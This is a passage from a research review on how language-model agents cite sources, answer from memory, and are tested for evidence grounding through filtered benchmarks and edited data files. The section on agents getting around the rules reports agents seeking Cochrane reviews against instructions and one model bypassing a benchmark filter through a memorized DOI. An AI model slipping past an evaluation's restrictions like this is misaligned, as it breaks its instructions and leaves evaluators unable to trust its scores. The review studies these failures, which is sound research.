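Abbas and colleagues didn't test any frontier models, because their detection methods need token probabilities that the companies don't release. The substitution itself needs only the model's answers, so anyone who controls the passages could try it on a frontier model. The result is hard to predict from models this small, because larger models memorize more but may also be better at detecting altered sources.

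### Can software detect an answer from memory?

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether software could tell, without repeating the question, which claims came from memory. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen claim from memory a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

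The usual entailment check scored between 0.45 and 0.55 on the six models, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The researchers argue that the check fails because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That explains the problem well for ordinary passages, but not in this experiment, because they had removed the remembered number from every passage. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 claims from memory matched the cited passage, compared with 96.5% of the other cited claims. A checker that compared the numbers would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the entailment models they used must be poor at detecting a wrong date.

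Walters and colleagues' results suggest that careful checking works when the model's memory and the source disagree. They asked seven model configurations about facts that had changed after training. The cited page contradicted 27 of the 33 outdated answers that had citations, but only 6 of the 694 up-to-date ones. If the page agrees with the model's memory, though, even a perfect entailment checker would find nothing wrong.

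Context attribution methods try to measure how much each passage contributed to an answer. The simplest method removes one passage at a time and records how far the answer's probability falls. It scored about 0.61 on average. ContextCite, which removes many random combinations of passages and fits a simple model to the results, scored 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B. Removing one passage often changes little because another passage, or the model's memory, supplies the same fact. Influence estimates have the same problem with claims that appear on thousands of training pages.

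The best detectors compared the model's probabilities at the disputed number with and without the passages, and scored about 0.79 on average. If a model already gives 1037 a high probability without the passages, adding them hardly changes its prediction, and the detector marks the answer as suspicious. But a model that can recall a fact can still take its answer from the passages. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without the passages for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the altered passages for 191 of them. Among those 220 claims, the detector's score fell to 0.65.

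A score of 0.79 is also less useful when few claims come from memory. Suppose 80 of 1,000 claims do, and a detector catches 70% of them but also flags 25% of the rest. It would flag 56 claims correctly and 230 incorrectly, so about one flag in five would be correct.

Whether flagging is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to miss a claim from memory compared with raising a false flag. If a miss is c times as bad, flagging helps only when the share of flags that are correct exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + c). If both errors are equally bad, that threshold is 50%, and the best share in the experiment was 45%. If a miss is five times as bad, the threshold falls to about 17%. With that weighting, flagging 35% of claims reduced the weighted total of errors for Qwen2.5-14B by 46% in the most favourable case. An evaluator who mainly wants a list of claims to check by hand might accept that many false flags.

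### How a citation forms inside a model

Since the text looks the same either way, some researchers have examined the model's internal calculations. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied some of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, from one run into the other. After each change they measured how strongly the model preferred to start a citation, with an opening bracket, over ending the sentence. The result is a share of the original difference:

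share restored = (preference after copying − preference with the irrelevant document) ÷ (preference with the relevant document − preference with the irrelevant document)

If the preference is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after copying, then copying has restored half of the difference.

Copying the activations for the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or remove the citation, even though the question was the same in both. The model seems to record when a name appears in both the document and the question, and to use this match to determine whether to cite. The activations for the answer mattered less. When the researchers made the components involved in citing 20% stronger, the model supplied more than 90% of the citations it had previously left out, and its answers hardly changed.

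They conclude that citing may run in parallel with answering and depend on a shortcut. The evidence is suggestive, but they studied one small model, mostly with a single short document. They also didn't trace the components that produce the answer, so the two processes may overlap more than this experiment can show.

Walters and colleagues found that a page can affect a model's calculations without changing its answer. They gave Qwen3-8B an outdated statement about a footballer's club along with a current page naming the new club. When the model failed, the new club ranked above the old one partway through the calculation, but the old club overtook it in the final layers. This complicates the definition of a faithful citation, which requires the document to have a causal effect but doesn't specify how large.

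*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports that a small classifier can detect from a model's internal state whether a document conflicts with the model's memory. The classifier could warn a user that an answer may ignore the document. It wouldn't identify a post-rationalized citation to a page that agrees with the model's memory, because there is no conflict to detect.

### When an agent searches for confirmation

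An agent that searches the web can post-rationalize on a larger scale, by starting with an answer and looking for pages to confirm it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested this on questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark meant to require difficult web searches. One model answered 44.5% of the questions correctly without tools, given four attempts at each. When the models did search, more than half of their queries relied on information that had first appeared in their own reasoning rather than in a retrieved page.

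Starting from a guess is fine if the evidence can change the conclusion, as it can when scientists test a hypothesis. But when the agents found a document supporting the correct answer, they used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

Agents sometimes choose their sources from memory too. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), 26.7% of the pages that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 tried to open were on sites that hadn't come up in its searches. Fewer of the addresses that conversational agents cite come from memory, at most 5% according to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026). Searches had returned nearly all the pages they cited, but the agents may still have known the answers before they searched.

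### Is a supporting source enough?

A source can support a claim even if the model did not get the claim from it. A historian who remembers a date and then looks up a reference for it has done nothing wrong. A reader who finds 1037 in a reliable history of the Seljuks has equally good evidence for the date whether or not the model used the book.

To judge whether a claim is true, it is usually enough to check that the cited source supports it, but a model may choose a source because it agrees with the answer. If the model retrieves five studies and cites the only one that supports its claim, a reader who checks the citation will find support and miss the four studies that contradict it. The reader needs to see those as well to judge whether the claim is true.

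A correct citation is little help in judging how a model reasons if the source agrees with the model's training text. A doctor treating a leukaemia patient whose cells have lost CD19 needs a model that will follow the patient's file when the file contradicts the textbook. A thousand correct citations from cases where the two agreed would give the doctor little reason to expect that. To find out, an evaluator has to change the source and ask again, which takes only one more answer per claim.

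## What if the sources an agent finds already state the conclusion?

Changing a source and asking again can show that a model follows what it reads. But if the source already states the conclusion, the model can follow it faithfully without weighing any evidence. Suppose a doctor asks an agent whether a talking therapy for insomnia helps people with cancer. The agent might read the 21 trials on the subject and judge what they add up to, or it might paraphrase the last paragraph of a review in which experts have already done that. It could cite its sources faithfully in either case.

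The doctor may well prefer the paraphrase, since the experts probably did the better job. But the paraphrase doesn't show whether the agent could draw a conclusion that nobody has published yet.

### Hiding the expert review

Jung, Diniz and colleagues tried to separate the two abilities with the benchmark SciConBench in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026). The benchmark uses reviews from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews. In each review, experts collect the studies on a medical question, judge their quality and write a short conclusion. A language model turned each review's objectives into a question, and the review's conclusion is the reference answer. The benchmark began with 9,107 reviews in January 2026 and had grown to 9,214 by October.

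The agents can search the web, open pages and search for papers, and a filter checks the results. It removes search results that come from Cochrane's sites, have "Cochrane" or a review's title in their own title, or appeared after the review. It also withholds any page whose text contains "Cochrane" or the review's title. The original trials stay available unless one of these rules excludes them. The researchers checked 150 tool outputs by hand and found that the filter had caught every copy of the target reviews. It missed only indirect material, such as news coverage of a review.

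To score an answer, language models split it and the reference into single facts and compare them:

precision = share of the answer's facts that the review supports × (1 − share that the review contradicts)

recall = share of the reference facts that the answer supports

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose an answer contains 20 facts, of which the review supports 10 and contradicts 2. Its precision is the share supported (0.5) times the share not contradicted (0.9), or 0.45. If it also covers 4 of the 10 reference facts, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 is about 0.42.

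The main test used 268 reviews published after January 2025, the latest training cutoff among the original models. All eight systems did worse with the filter on. OpenAI's o3-deep-research scored highest under the filter, with an F1 of 0.337, compared with 0.508 on the open web. GPT-6.1 Sol has since reached 0.411 on a newer set of 185 reviews, though Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 0.312.

The researchers also tested seven models without any tools, so that they had to answer from memory.

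| Model | F1 from memory | F1 with open web | F1 with filtered web |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.316 | 0.445 | 0.326 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.298 | 0.469 | 0.320 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.311 | 0.338 | 0.308 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.228 | 0.389 | 0.248 |

With the review hidden, searching the remaining literature added almost nothing on this measure, even though the answers would have come with citations. No model scored more than 0.022 higher with search than from memory, and three scored lower.

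Jung and colleagues conclude that much of the open-web score came from finding the finished review. That is probably right, but the filter is imprecise. Many medical papers mention Cochrane only because they cite one of its reviews or use its method for rating trials. In the hand check, about one in 15 of the outputs the filter removed was harmless. The filter also misses some ready-made conclusions. Another group's review of the same trials would pass if it was older and didn't mention Cochrane, so even the filtered scores may include some copying.

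The reviews contradicted only 6.3% of the facts that o3-deep-research gave with the filter on, so an F1 of 0.337 doesn't mean that two thirds of the answer was wrong. The reviews neither supported nor contradicted another 48.7%, some of which may be true. The researchers list one answer as reversing a treatment's effect because it said that early open surgery for a brain haemorrhage hadn't significantly improved survival or recovery, while the Cochrane review concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve both. Early open surgery is only one way to remove a clot, so both statements could be true. The experts' own conclusions score 0.95 when submitted as answers, but nobody has measured what a second team of experts would score.

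### How agents got around the rules

In *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?*, Jung describes logs in which agents looked for Cochrane reviews despite instructions not to use them. DeepSeek V4 Pro also got past the filter. It had memorized a review's DOI, the permanent identifier of a published article, and used the page browser to request the text from Europe PMC, a database of biomedical papers. The researchers closed that route, but an earlier version of a review can still get through if it had a different title.

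Agents that could reach the review often failed to copy it correctly. OpenEvidence, an assistant for doctors, scored 0.522 on the open web, and about half of its answers contradicted the review at least once. The researchers read 20 logs from the benchmark and found that agents had made mistakes combining the evidence in 18. Some answers called a treatment effective even though the agent had retrieved the review describing the evidence as "very uncertain".

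### When the answer key is online

Older benchmarks have a cruder version of the problem, because people have posted the questions and answers on the web. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted these leaks into three classes in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. In metadata leakage, the search results include web addresses associated with the benchmark, such as that of a site hosting its data. In question-context leakage, the agent retrieves the question's wording or source passage without the answer. In explicit answer leakage, it retrieves both the question and the answer.

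In tests of the open agent Tongyi Deep Research on six medical benchmarks, leaks were most common on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams.

| What the agent's searches returned | Questions | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No leak | 533 | 90.2% |
| Metadata only | 934 | 84.4% |
| Metadata and question context | 115 | 61.7% |
| Metadata and an explicit answer | 324 | 97.5% |
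| All three | 183 | 90.2% |

Accuracy was lowest where the agent found the question but no answer, probably because those questions were harder rather than because their wording misled it. An agent searches longer when a question is hard, so it has more chances to find a leak.

We can avoid some of this difficulty by comparing the agent's answer when a leak occurs with its answer one step later. On MedMCQA, accuracy rose from 19% to 79% when the leak contained an explicit answer and from 14% to 26% when it contained question context, but fell from 28% to 17% when it contained metadata. These changes are noisy too, because the researchers counted a step with no answer as wrong. Across the six benchmarks, only explicit answers raised accuracy consistently.

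Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on a set of 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That figure matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 without a leak (20.8%). But the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149, which could have added at most 2 percentage points. The rest of the gap may just reflect which questions were in each group. On MedMCQA, where answers leaked for nearly a quarter of the questions, excluding those questions lowers the score from 87% to about 85%.

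Leaks can also be common but make little difference to the score. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on the US medical licensing exam. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without. But when an agent has opened such a page, you can't tell from a correct answer whether it reasoned, remembered or copied.

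Another agent, Valyu, had no such leaks on MedQA, perhaps because it searches selected sources such as the medical database PubMed. But its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. The leaked page is presumably often the study behind the question, which a researcher would want the agent to find in ordinary use.

### Many papers, few data

Even without an answer key, an agent may find dozens of papers that repeat one result. Greenberg's *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009) documents a case from before language models. Many researchers believed that in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and are damaged by it. Greenberg collected all 242 English-language papers in PubMed that addressed the claim and mapped the 675 citations supporting their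 statements about it.

Few of the papers had any data on the claim. Four influential ones reported data supporting it, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably described mostly the same data. Six others reported data that weakened or refuted the claim. Three of those six, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients in total. They reported no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres.

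Yet the four favourable papers received 94% of the citations to these data. Most readers would have reached those papers through reviews. Greenberg traced every chain of citations and found that 95% passed through four reviews by one research group, none of which contained data on the claim. Some statements became more certain as authors repeated them. One paper suggested that the protein deposits "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it for the unqualified statement that the deposits come first.

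When Greenberg simulated a literature in which every supportive statement also cited the contrary data available at the time, five of the six neglected papers became authorities too. The contrary data had been published, but other papers rarely cited them. An agent that searched the real literature and followed its references would have found overwhelming agreement, and most of the citations would have passed a check of whether the cited paper supported the claim.

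The problem also occurs outside medicine. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* applies a similar method to claims about irrigation's role in food production and water use. It traces citations back through two networks, of 764 and 2,926 documents, to see whether they end in a source that has no citation or doesn't make the claim at all.

### Do models count copies as separate evidence?

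A copied source adds no independent confirmation, but real sources are often only partly independent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested whether models can handle such sources. They gave models six reports on a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being right, and they told the models in the prompt how closely the errors within a source were related.

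Suppose one report from a source raises confidence in a claim from 50% to 65%. Three agreeing reports from that source justify 86% confidence if their errors are independent, but only 65% if they are copies. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, the three reports count as about 1.7 independent ones and justify 74%.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the reports almost exactly the right weight. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model run without its reasoning mode, treated three copies as 2.9 independent reports. So the best models can do the calculation, at least when someone tells them which reports share a source and how closely they are related, information that web pages rarely include.

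The way software divides up a text can alone influence a small model's answer. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four open models the same 160 words from a single document, either as one record or as four. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it favoured by 10 to 33 percentage points. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that paraphrases of the same evidence can also influence answers, although larger models changed their answers less.

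Extra copies of a source seem to increase its influence on a model's answer without making the answer much more accurate. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) compared giving a model up to five copies of a document, five paraphrases of it or five different documents. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, copies and paraphrases barely improved accuracy, while different documents improved it a lot.

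Software can't reliably find the copies by comparing texts. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested this on news stories and found that embedding models rated independent reports of an event nearly as similar to the original story as rewrites of that story. Liu and colleagues also prove a more general limit. Two articles reporting that a drug cut deaths by 12% may describe one trial or two, and if the wording would be the same either way, no program that reads only the text can tell which.

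Shao and colleagues cite *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) as showing that a model can recognize that reports share an origin and still not take this into account when weighing them.

The model's memory may be another copy of the sources' conclusion, since it comes partly from the same web pages. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt a source's error more often when it matches an answer that was already plausible to them. A popular mistake is likely to match such an answer because it also appears in the training text.

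### Counting datasets instead of pages

The obvious remedy is to trace each claim to the data behind it and count the datasets. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses this as a grading rule for search agents. A language model groups the cited sources by "evidence root", meaning the interview, experiment or dataset that produced the evidence. Two articles based on the same press release share a root, and so do two queries of the same database. An answer passes if its sources come from at least two different roots.

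The rule is too lenient in Greenberg's case. The four favourable papers came from one laboratory, but a grader could count their experiments as separate roots and pass an answer that cited them. The rule also applies only to the sources an answer cites, so a grader using it wouldn't find out that the agent had left out the six contrary papers. A stricter check would require a search for all the relevant datasets, including contrary ones, which is much of the work of a systematic review.

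Counting each source only once can also cause errors. A laboratory's second study, done on new patients, adds evidence even if it shares some weaknesses with the first. Shao and colleagues told models to use only the first report from each source. When the reports were independent, this instruction moved the answers of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol about 21 percentage points (root mean square) away from the correct probability. It made Claude Haiku 5.5 more accurate when the reports were copies and less accurate when they were independent. For models that overcount repeated reports, training may work better than a fixed instruction. *Whose Facts Win?* reports that fine-tuning, combined with a prompt about credibility, taught models to ignore repetition while still preferring credible sources.

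Hiding the reviews, as SciConBench does, makes sense in a test but would be a bad way to do research. A good review records which trials were poorly run and why its authors excluded others, and an agent that can't read it may give a flawed trial full weight. SciConBench's filter also hides newer papers, including any that correct the older ones.

Filtering search results cannot remove what a model memorized. If we test only on reviews published after the training cutoff, the model can't have memorized those exact texts, but Cochrane regularly updates old reviews, and most updates leave the conclusion unchanged. So a model that memorized the 2020 version of a review could often state the 2025 conclusion without reading any of the trials.

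## Does the answer change when the evidence changes?

Evaluators can edit data so that it no longer supports a conclusion a model has memorized, even though they can't remove that conclusion from the model. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* does this with files of single-cell data. One question is which gene identified endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7, and the correct answer is PECAM1.

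The researchers deleted the gene PECAM1 from the file and gave the edited file to an agent running Claude Opus 5.5. The agent reported that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" but still answered PECAM1, as "the only option left", and received full marks.

### Three ways to edit a file

For each question, the researchers chose in advance a statistic that determines which answer the data support. For the tendon question, the statistic was each gene's average expression in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells. The supported answer is the gene with the largest difference, which is PECAM1 in the original file. The researchers then made three edited versions of the file.

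| Edit | Change to the file | Supported answer | Grounded response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Shuffles cells and genes, renames donors | PECAM1 | Keep the answer |
| Withdrawn | Deletes PECAM1 | None | Change the answer, or report that the data can't decide |
| Reversed | Swaps the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell | PAX7 | Answer PAX7 |

The researchers made different edits for other questions. For example, to remove the evidence for a difference between patients and healthy people, they left out one of the groups. They recalculated the statistic on every version to confirm that each edit had worked.

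During development, one agent discovered a swap from an old file name left in the header of a compressed file. Some files also contained summaries calculated before the edit. To keep these traces from revealing the edits, the researchers re-saved every version, including the original, with a program that removed them.

### Evidence-grounded accuracy

The main measure gives credit only if an agent passes three tests on the same question:

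evidence-grounded accuracy = P(the original answer is correct, and the agent changes its answer or reports the gap when the evidence is withdrawn, and it gives the newly supported answer when the evidence is reversed)

Six agents answered the tendon question in 16 runs, and all 16 chose PECAM1 on the original file. Eleven kept that answer after both the deletion and the swap. Two runs of GPT-5.6 Terra kept it after the deletion but switched to PAX7 after the swap. Only the three runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 both reported that the question was undecided after the deletion and switched to PAX7 after the swap. Accuracy on this question was therefore 100%, but evidence-grounded accuracy was 19% (3 of 16).

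The measure is rather strict about runs like Terra's. The three wrong options are markers of other cell types, so an agent can check them in the file, find that none fits endothelial cells, and choose PECAM1 by elimination. This is a legitimate use of the data, but it earns no credit unless the agent also reports that PECAM1 is missing.

### Why a single run can't prove grounding

The researchers argue that no evaluator can certify from one run that an agent's answer rests on the evidence. Suppose two agents write the same code, get the same output and give the same answer on the original file, but on the reversed file one would switch to PAX7 and the other would stay with PECAM1. An evaluator who has only the original runs cannot tell the agents apart and must give both the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them. Such a pair is possible for almost any run.

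This argument means that a single run can't prove an answer was grounded, but the run can still provide evidence. If agents that calculate the right statistic usually base their answers on it, then seeing the calculation should make an evaluator more confident that this agent did too. A run can prove that an answer was *not* grounded, since an agent that never opened the file would have given the same answer whatever the file contained. The argument applies only to evaluators who rely on what the agent did, not to methods that examine the model's internal calculations.

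### How the agents responded

The questions came from BAISBench, a benchmark of 193 multiple-choice questions about published single-cell studies. Only 22 of them could be answered with a single statistic, and the researchers dropped four of those because the original data didn't support the official answer, leaving 18. Three Claude models answered each question three times on every version of its file.

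The Claude agents' evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%, lower than both the 95% they scored with the data and the 83% they scored without it. Random variation doesn't explain the gap, because answers on the harmless version matched those on the original 98% of the time, the same rate as for two runs on an identical file.

| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed data | Evidence-grounded |
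|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni (runs Sonnet 5) | 100% | not tested | 67% | 39% |

When the researchers withdrew the evidence, the Claude agents typically worked for 49 seconds instead of 30 and usually still gave the old answer. In 35% of runs they said the question couldn't be answered from the data, but in 84% of those runs they chose the old answer anyway, though the questions didn't offer a way to abstain. When the researchers reversed the evidence, the agents followed it in 61% of runs and kept the old answer in 30%.

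About one in five correct runs fitted the elimination pattern. Counting those runs as using the data would put the grounded share closer to 60%.

Haiku was the least accurate agent but had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. With six agents, the relationship between the two measures isn't statistically significant, so this doesn't establish that models which know more pay less attention to data. Part of Haiku's lead came from cases where it changed its answer after evidence was withdrawn but didn't report that anything was missing. On a stricter version of the measure that requires this report, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

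The sample has only 18 multiple-choice questions, all about one kind of biological data, because the researchers had to build and check each edit by hand. The 95% interval for how often Opus followed reversed data runs from 39% to 80%, so the table can't rank the agents reliably. But every agent lost more than a third of its accuracy under the stricter evidence-grounding standard.

Tests on other kinds of evidence have found similar failures. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) edited passages of text. Its agent responded correctly to 92% of paraphrases, which should not change the answer, but to only 69% of edits that changed the meaning. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) edited pictures to contradict what people would expect, and found that many wrong answers matched the expectation. Its main test stated the expectation, though, which may have encouraged those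 errors.

### Hiding the names of the genes

An agent might keep the old answer because it can't analyse the reversed data, or because what it remembers about the genes overrides the analysis. To find out which, the researchers replaced every gene name in ten questions and their files with a meaningless code.

When the Claude agents couldn't recognise the genes, their accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, which is close to guessing. With data, it fell only from 94% to 91%. The share of runs that followed reversed data rose from 58% to 93%, and evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%. The agents could therefore analyse the reversed files well enough, but usually did so only when they couldn't recognise the genes.

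It's less clear why the names made such a difference, because the experiment doesn't separate careless recall from deliberate distrust of the data. An agent that sees only codes can't recall the textbook answer, but it also can't tell that the file contradicts the textbook, so it has no reason to suspect an error. Across all 18 questions, agents followed reversed data slightly more often when they had answered correctly without data (62%) than when they hadn't (57%), which is hard to explain if knowing the answer is the main obstacle to following the data.

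Hiding names also works on tasks that have no single correct answer. Cuccarese (2026), in *Epistemic Blinding*, asked Claude to choose the 20 best drug targets from 100 genes in each of four cancers, using only a table of measurements. When he replaced the names with codes, an average of 16% of the choices changed. In colorectal cancer, Claude ranked the gene KRAS fifth under a code and first under its own name. Claude justified the higher rank by citing the gene's "proven therapeutic tractability", which the table didn't mention.

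Both versions included the same number of targets with approved drugs, so the test doesn't show that either ranking is better. Knowing that drugs can act on KRAS is useful, and a company choosing targets might well want that knowledge included. Some of the 16% may be ordinary variation between runs. A code can also fail to hide a famous gene, because a mutation rate of 42% in colorectal cancer is enough to identify KRAS.

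### Do graders reward agents for following the data?

BAISBench gives marks for matching the official answer, which stays the same when the data are reversed, so an agent that follows the reversed data almost inevitably loses marks. When a run that followed the reversal is compared with one that didn't, the run that followed it scores higher only about 11% of the time, counting ties as half.

AI judges could have done better, because they read a condensed record of the analysis, including any statement that evidence was missing. But the researchers also gave them the original answer key, as an ordinary benchmark would, and didn't tell them about the edits. Claude Opus 5.5 preferred the run that followed the data 12% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol 10%. For one question about tooth decay, the researchers removed all the samples of deep decay. Three agents reported that the samples were missing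 but still gave the textbook answer, and the Claude judge gave each of them 7 out of 10.

The researchers tried several repairs, including adding the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer". The Claude agents never chose it on the original files but chose it in 57% of runs with withdrawn evidence. The credit they received for the old answer fell from 77% to 31%. The option helped much less with reversed evidence, where it isn't the right answer.

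Another fix was to tell the judges that matching the answer key wasn't enough and that they must give low scores to answers the agent's own analysis didn't support. The Claude judge then preferred the run that followed the reversal 83% of the time, and the GPT judge 73%. The tooth-decay answers fell to 3 out of 10. The judges still gave some credit to answers given after the evidence was gone.

The test needs a different fix for numerical problems, because an agent can respond to the data and still miss the correct value. In a synthetic genetics problem, Opus estimated the difference between patients and controls as 1.87. After the researchers swapped the two groups, it answered −1.87. The true values were 2.40 and −2.40, so it scored zero both times. The researchers suggest also checking whether an agent's answer changes in the way the edit requires, even if the original answer was inaccurate.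 Across four such problems, the Claude agents' answers changed as required 53% of the time. Their answers agreed about as often (47%) when they analysed the same data twice, so imprecise analysis seems to be the main difficulty on these problems.

### Reading an agent's working

Some researchers search an agent's trace (its written reasoning, actions and results) for evidence that the agent ignored. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks such as identifying chemicals in a solution. They used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which newer models have since overtaken.

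The paper reports that agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. These figures come from about 620 traces that Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled, out of 25,000 runs. Claude marked each step by type, such as hypothesis, test or evidence, and drew links between steps. A trace counted towards the 68% if at least one result had no link to a later judgement or hypothesis.

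In one trace, an agent trying to identify a molecule requested a list of 20 candidate structures, which included the correct one. It then ignored the list and guessed structures one at a time. Changing the data could show that an answer didn't depend on such a list, but the trace shows where the agent stopped using it.

The 68% is hard to interpret, partly because a longer trace is more likely to contain an unused result. If an agent fails to use one result in ten, a trace with 11 results has a 69% chance of containing at least one. The labelling rules also counted every tool output as evidence, even a list of files. This may be why the rate was higher for routine procedures (82%) than for tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%), and higher for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (81%) than for GPT-OSS-120B (35%), which made fewer tool calls.

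The instructions also told Claude to leave out a link if it was unsure, and each missing link could make evidence look ignored. Experts who reviewed 25 traces agreed with 95.7% of the labels, but people checking existing labels can easily fail to notice that a link is missing.

Even perfect labels would describe only what the agent wrote. An agent can use a result without mentioning it, or discuss one that has no effect on its answer. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut off models' written reasoning at different points and asked for an immediate answer. On school maths problems, the models often answered correctly before the answer had appeared in their reasoning. The effect mostly disappeared on competition problems, and the models were fairly small, but it shows that a model can work out an answer before its written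 steps reach it.

Editing the data given to a model can at least show whether its answer depends on them. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* quotes the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati as saying that it is generally impossible to tell whether a system solves a problem by reasoning or from memory. This is a fair warning about reasoning traces, but it is too pessimistic about experiments that change the data.

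### When should an agent distrust the data?

A good scientist doesn't assume that every data file is correct. Rhodopsin, the light-sensitive protein in the eye's rod cells, is made from a gene called RHO. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* altered a data file so that the gene appeared active in the cones, the cells that detect colour, instead of the rods. Claude Sonnet 5 found the reversed pattern, concluded that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated" and answered rods. Its suspicion was reasonable, because the column had been altered.

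Bayes' rule shows when it is rational to keep the old answer. Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that the textbook is right. If it is right, perhaps 5% of files would show the reversed pattern because of labelling mistakes, and if it is wrong, nearly all files would show it. A file that shows it therefore favours the alternative by about 20 to 1. Dividing 99 by 20 leaves odds of roughly 5 to 1 for the textbook, so the probability that it is right falls from 99% to 83%. The old answer is still the best one, but the agent should be much less certain of it.

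A second, independent file with the same pattern would reduce the odds to about 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and the agent should then change its answer.

An agent can reasonably keep the old answer if that answer is still more likely to be right, provided it reports the conflict. An agent that answers only "rods" should also tell the user that the file shows RHO in the cones, because the user can then check the labels, or may have discovered something new. Similarly, if test results show that a patient's leukaemia cells have lost CD19, the doctor needs to hear about the conflict even if the agent suspects a laboratory error.

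Sonnet reported the conflict over RHO, but most runs that kept the old answer after a reversal never mentioned a conflict. The agents also had to rate how well the data supported their answers, and these ratings gave a weaker sign of the conflict. Only 13% of the runs that kept the old answer claimed full support, compared with 84% of runs that followed the reversal. Evidence-grounded accuracy doesn't reflect this difference, and a well-explained refusal to follow reversed data gets no credit. The judge with the stricter instructions gave Sonnet's RHO answer only 2 out of 10, which seems harsh. It might be fairer to accept either the new answer or a clear report of the conflict.

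Reasonable distrust probably explains only part of the result. Some reversals produced biologically ordinary data, such as a different mix of cell types, and agents followed those only slightly more often (67%, compared with 61% overall). The wording of some questions is a better reason for not following the data. In the tendon question, agents had to say which marker "was used" to identify the cells, which could refer to the published study. A memory of that study would then be good evidence even if the file showed something different.

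### Do models weigh memory and data sensibly?

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much contrary data it takes to change a model's predictions in *Variable names provide priors*. In one task, models predicted how far a beam would bend, which depends much more on its depth than on its width. The researchers first gave five examples in which depth and width were equal, so only the names showed which measurement mattered more. They then replaced some of these with examples in which the roles were swapped, so that width mattered more than depth.

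The researchers scored predictions from +1, if they followed the names, to −1, if they followed the swapped roles. Across 12 tasks, the median score was 0.89 when no examples contradicted the names and −0.24 when all five did. Without meaningful names, the median fell to −0.86 after five such examples, so the names slowed the change but didn't prevent it. When the researchers used 20 examples, the influence of the names fell towards zero as contradictions accumulated, and four of the five models changed their predictions roughly in line with Bayes' rule.

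The models differed greatly in how much weight they gave the names. On a scale from 0 (the names had no influence) to 1 (the model ignored the examples completely), DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.04 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.81. Relying on the names helped when the examples couldn't settle the question. In those cases, Gemini's typical error was 17%, compared with 46% for DeepSeek. But Ma and colleagues warn that a model like Gemini may discount new scientific observations, which are often few and at odds with established knowledge.

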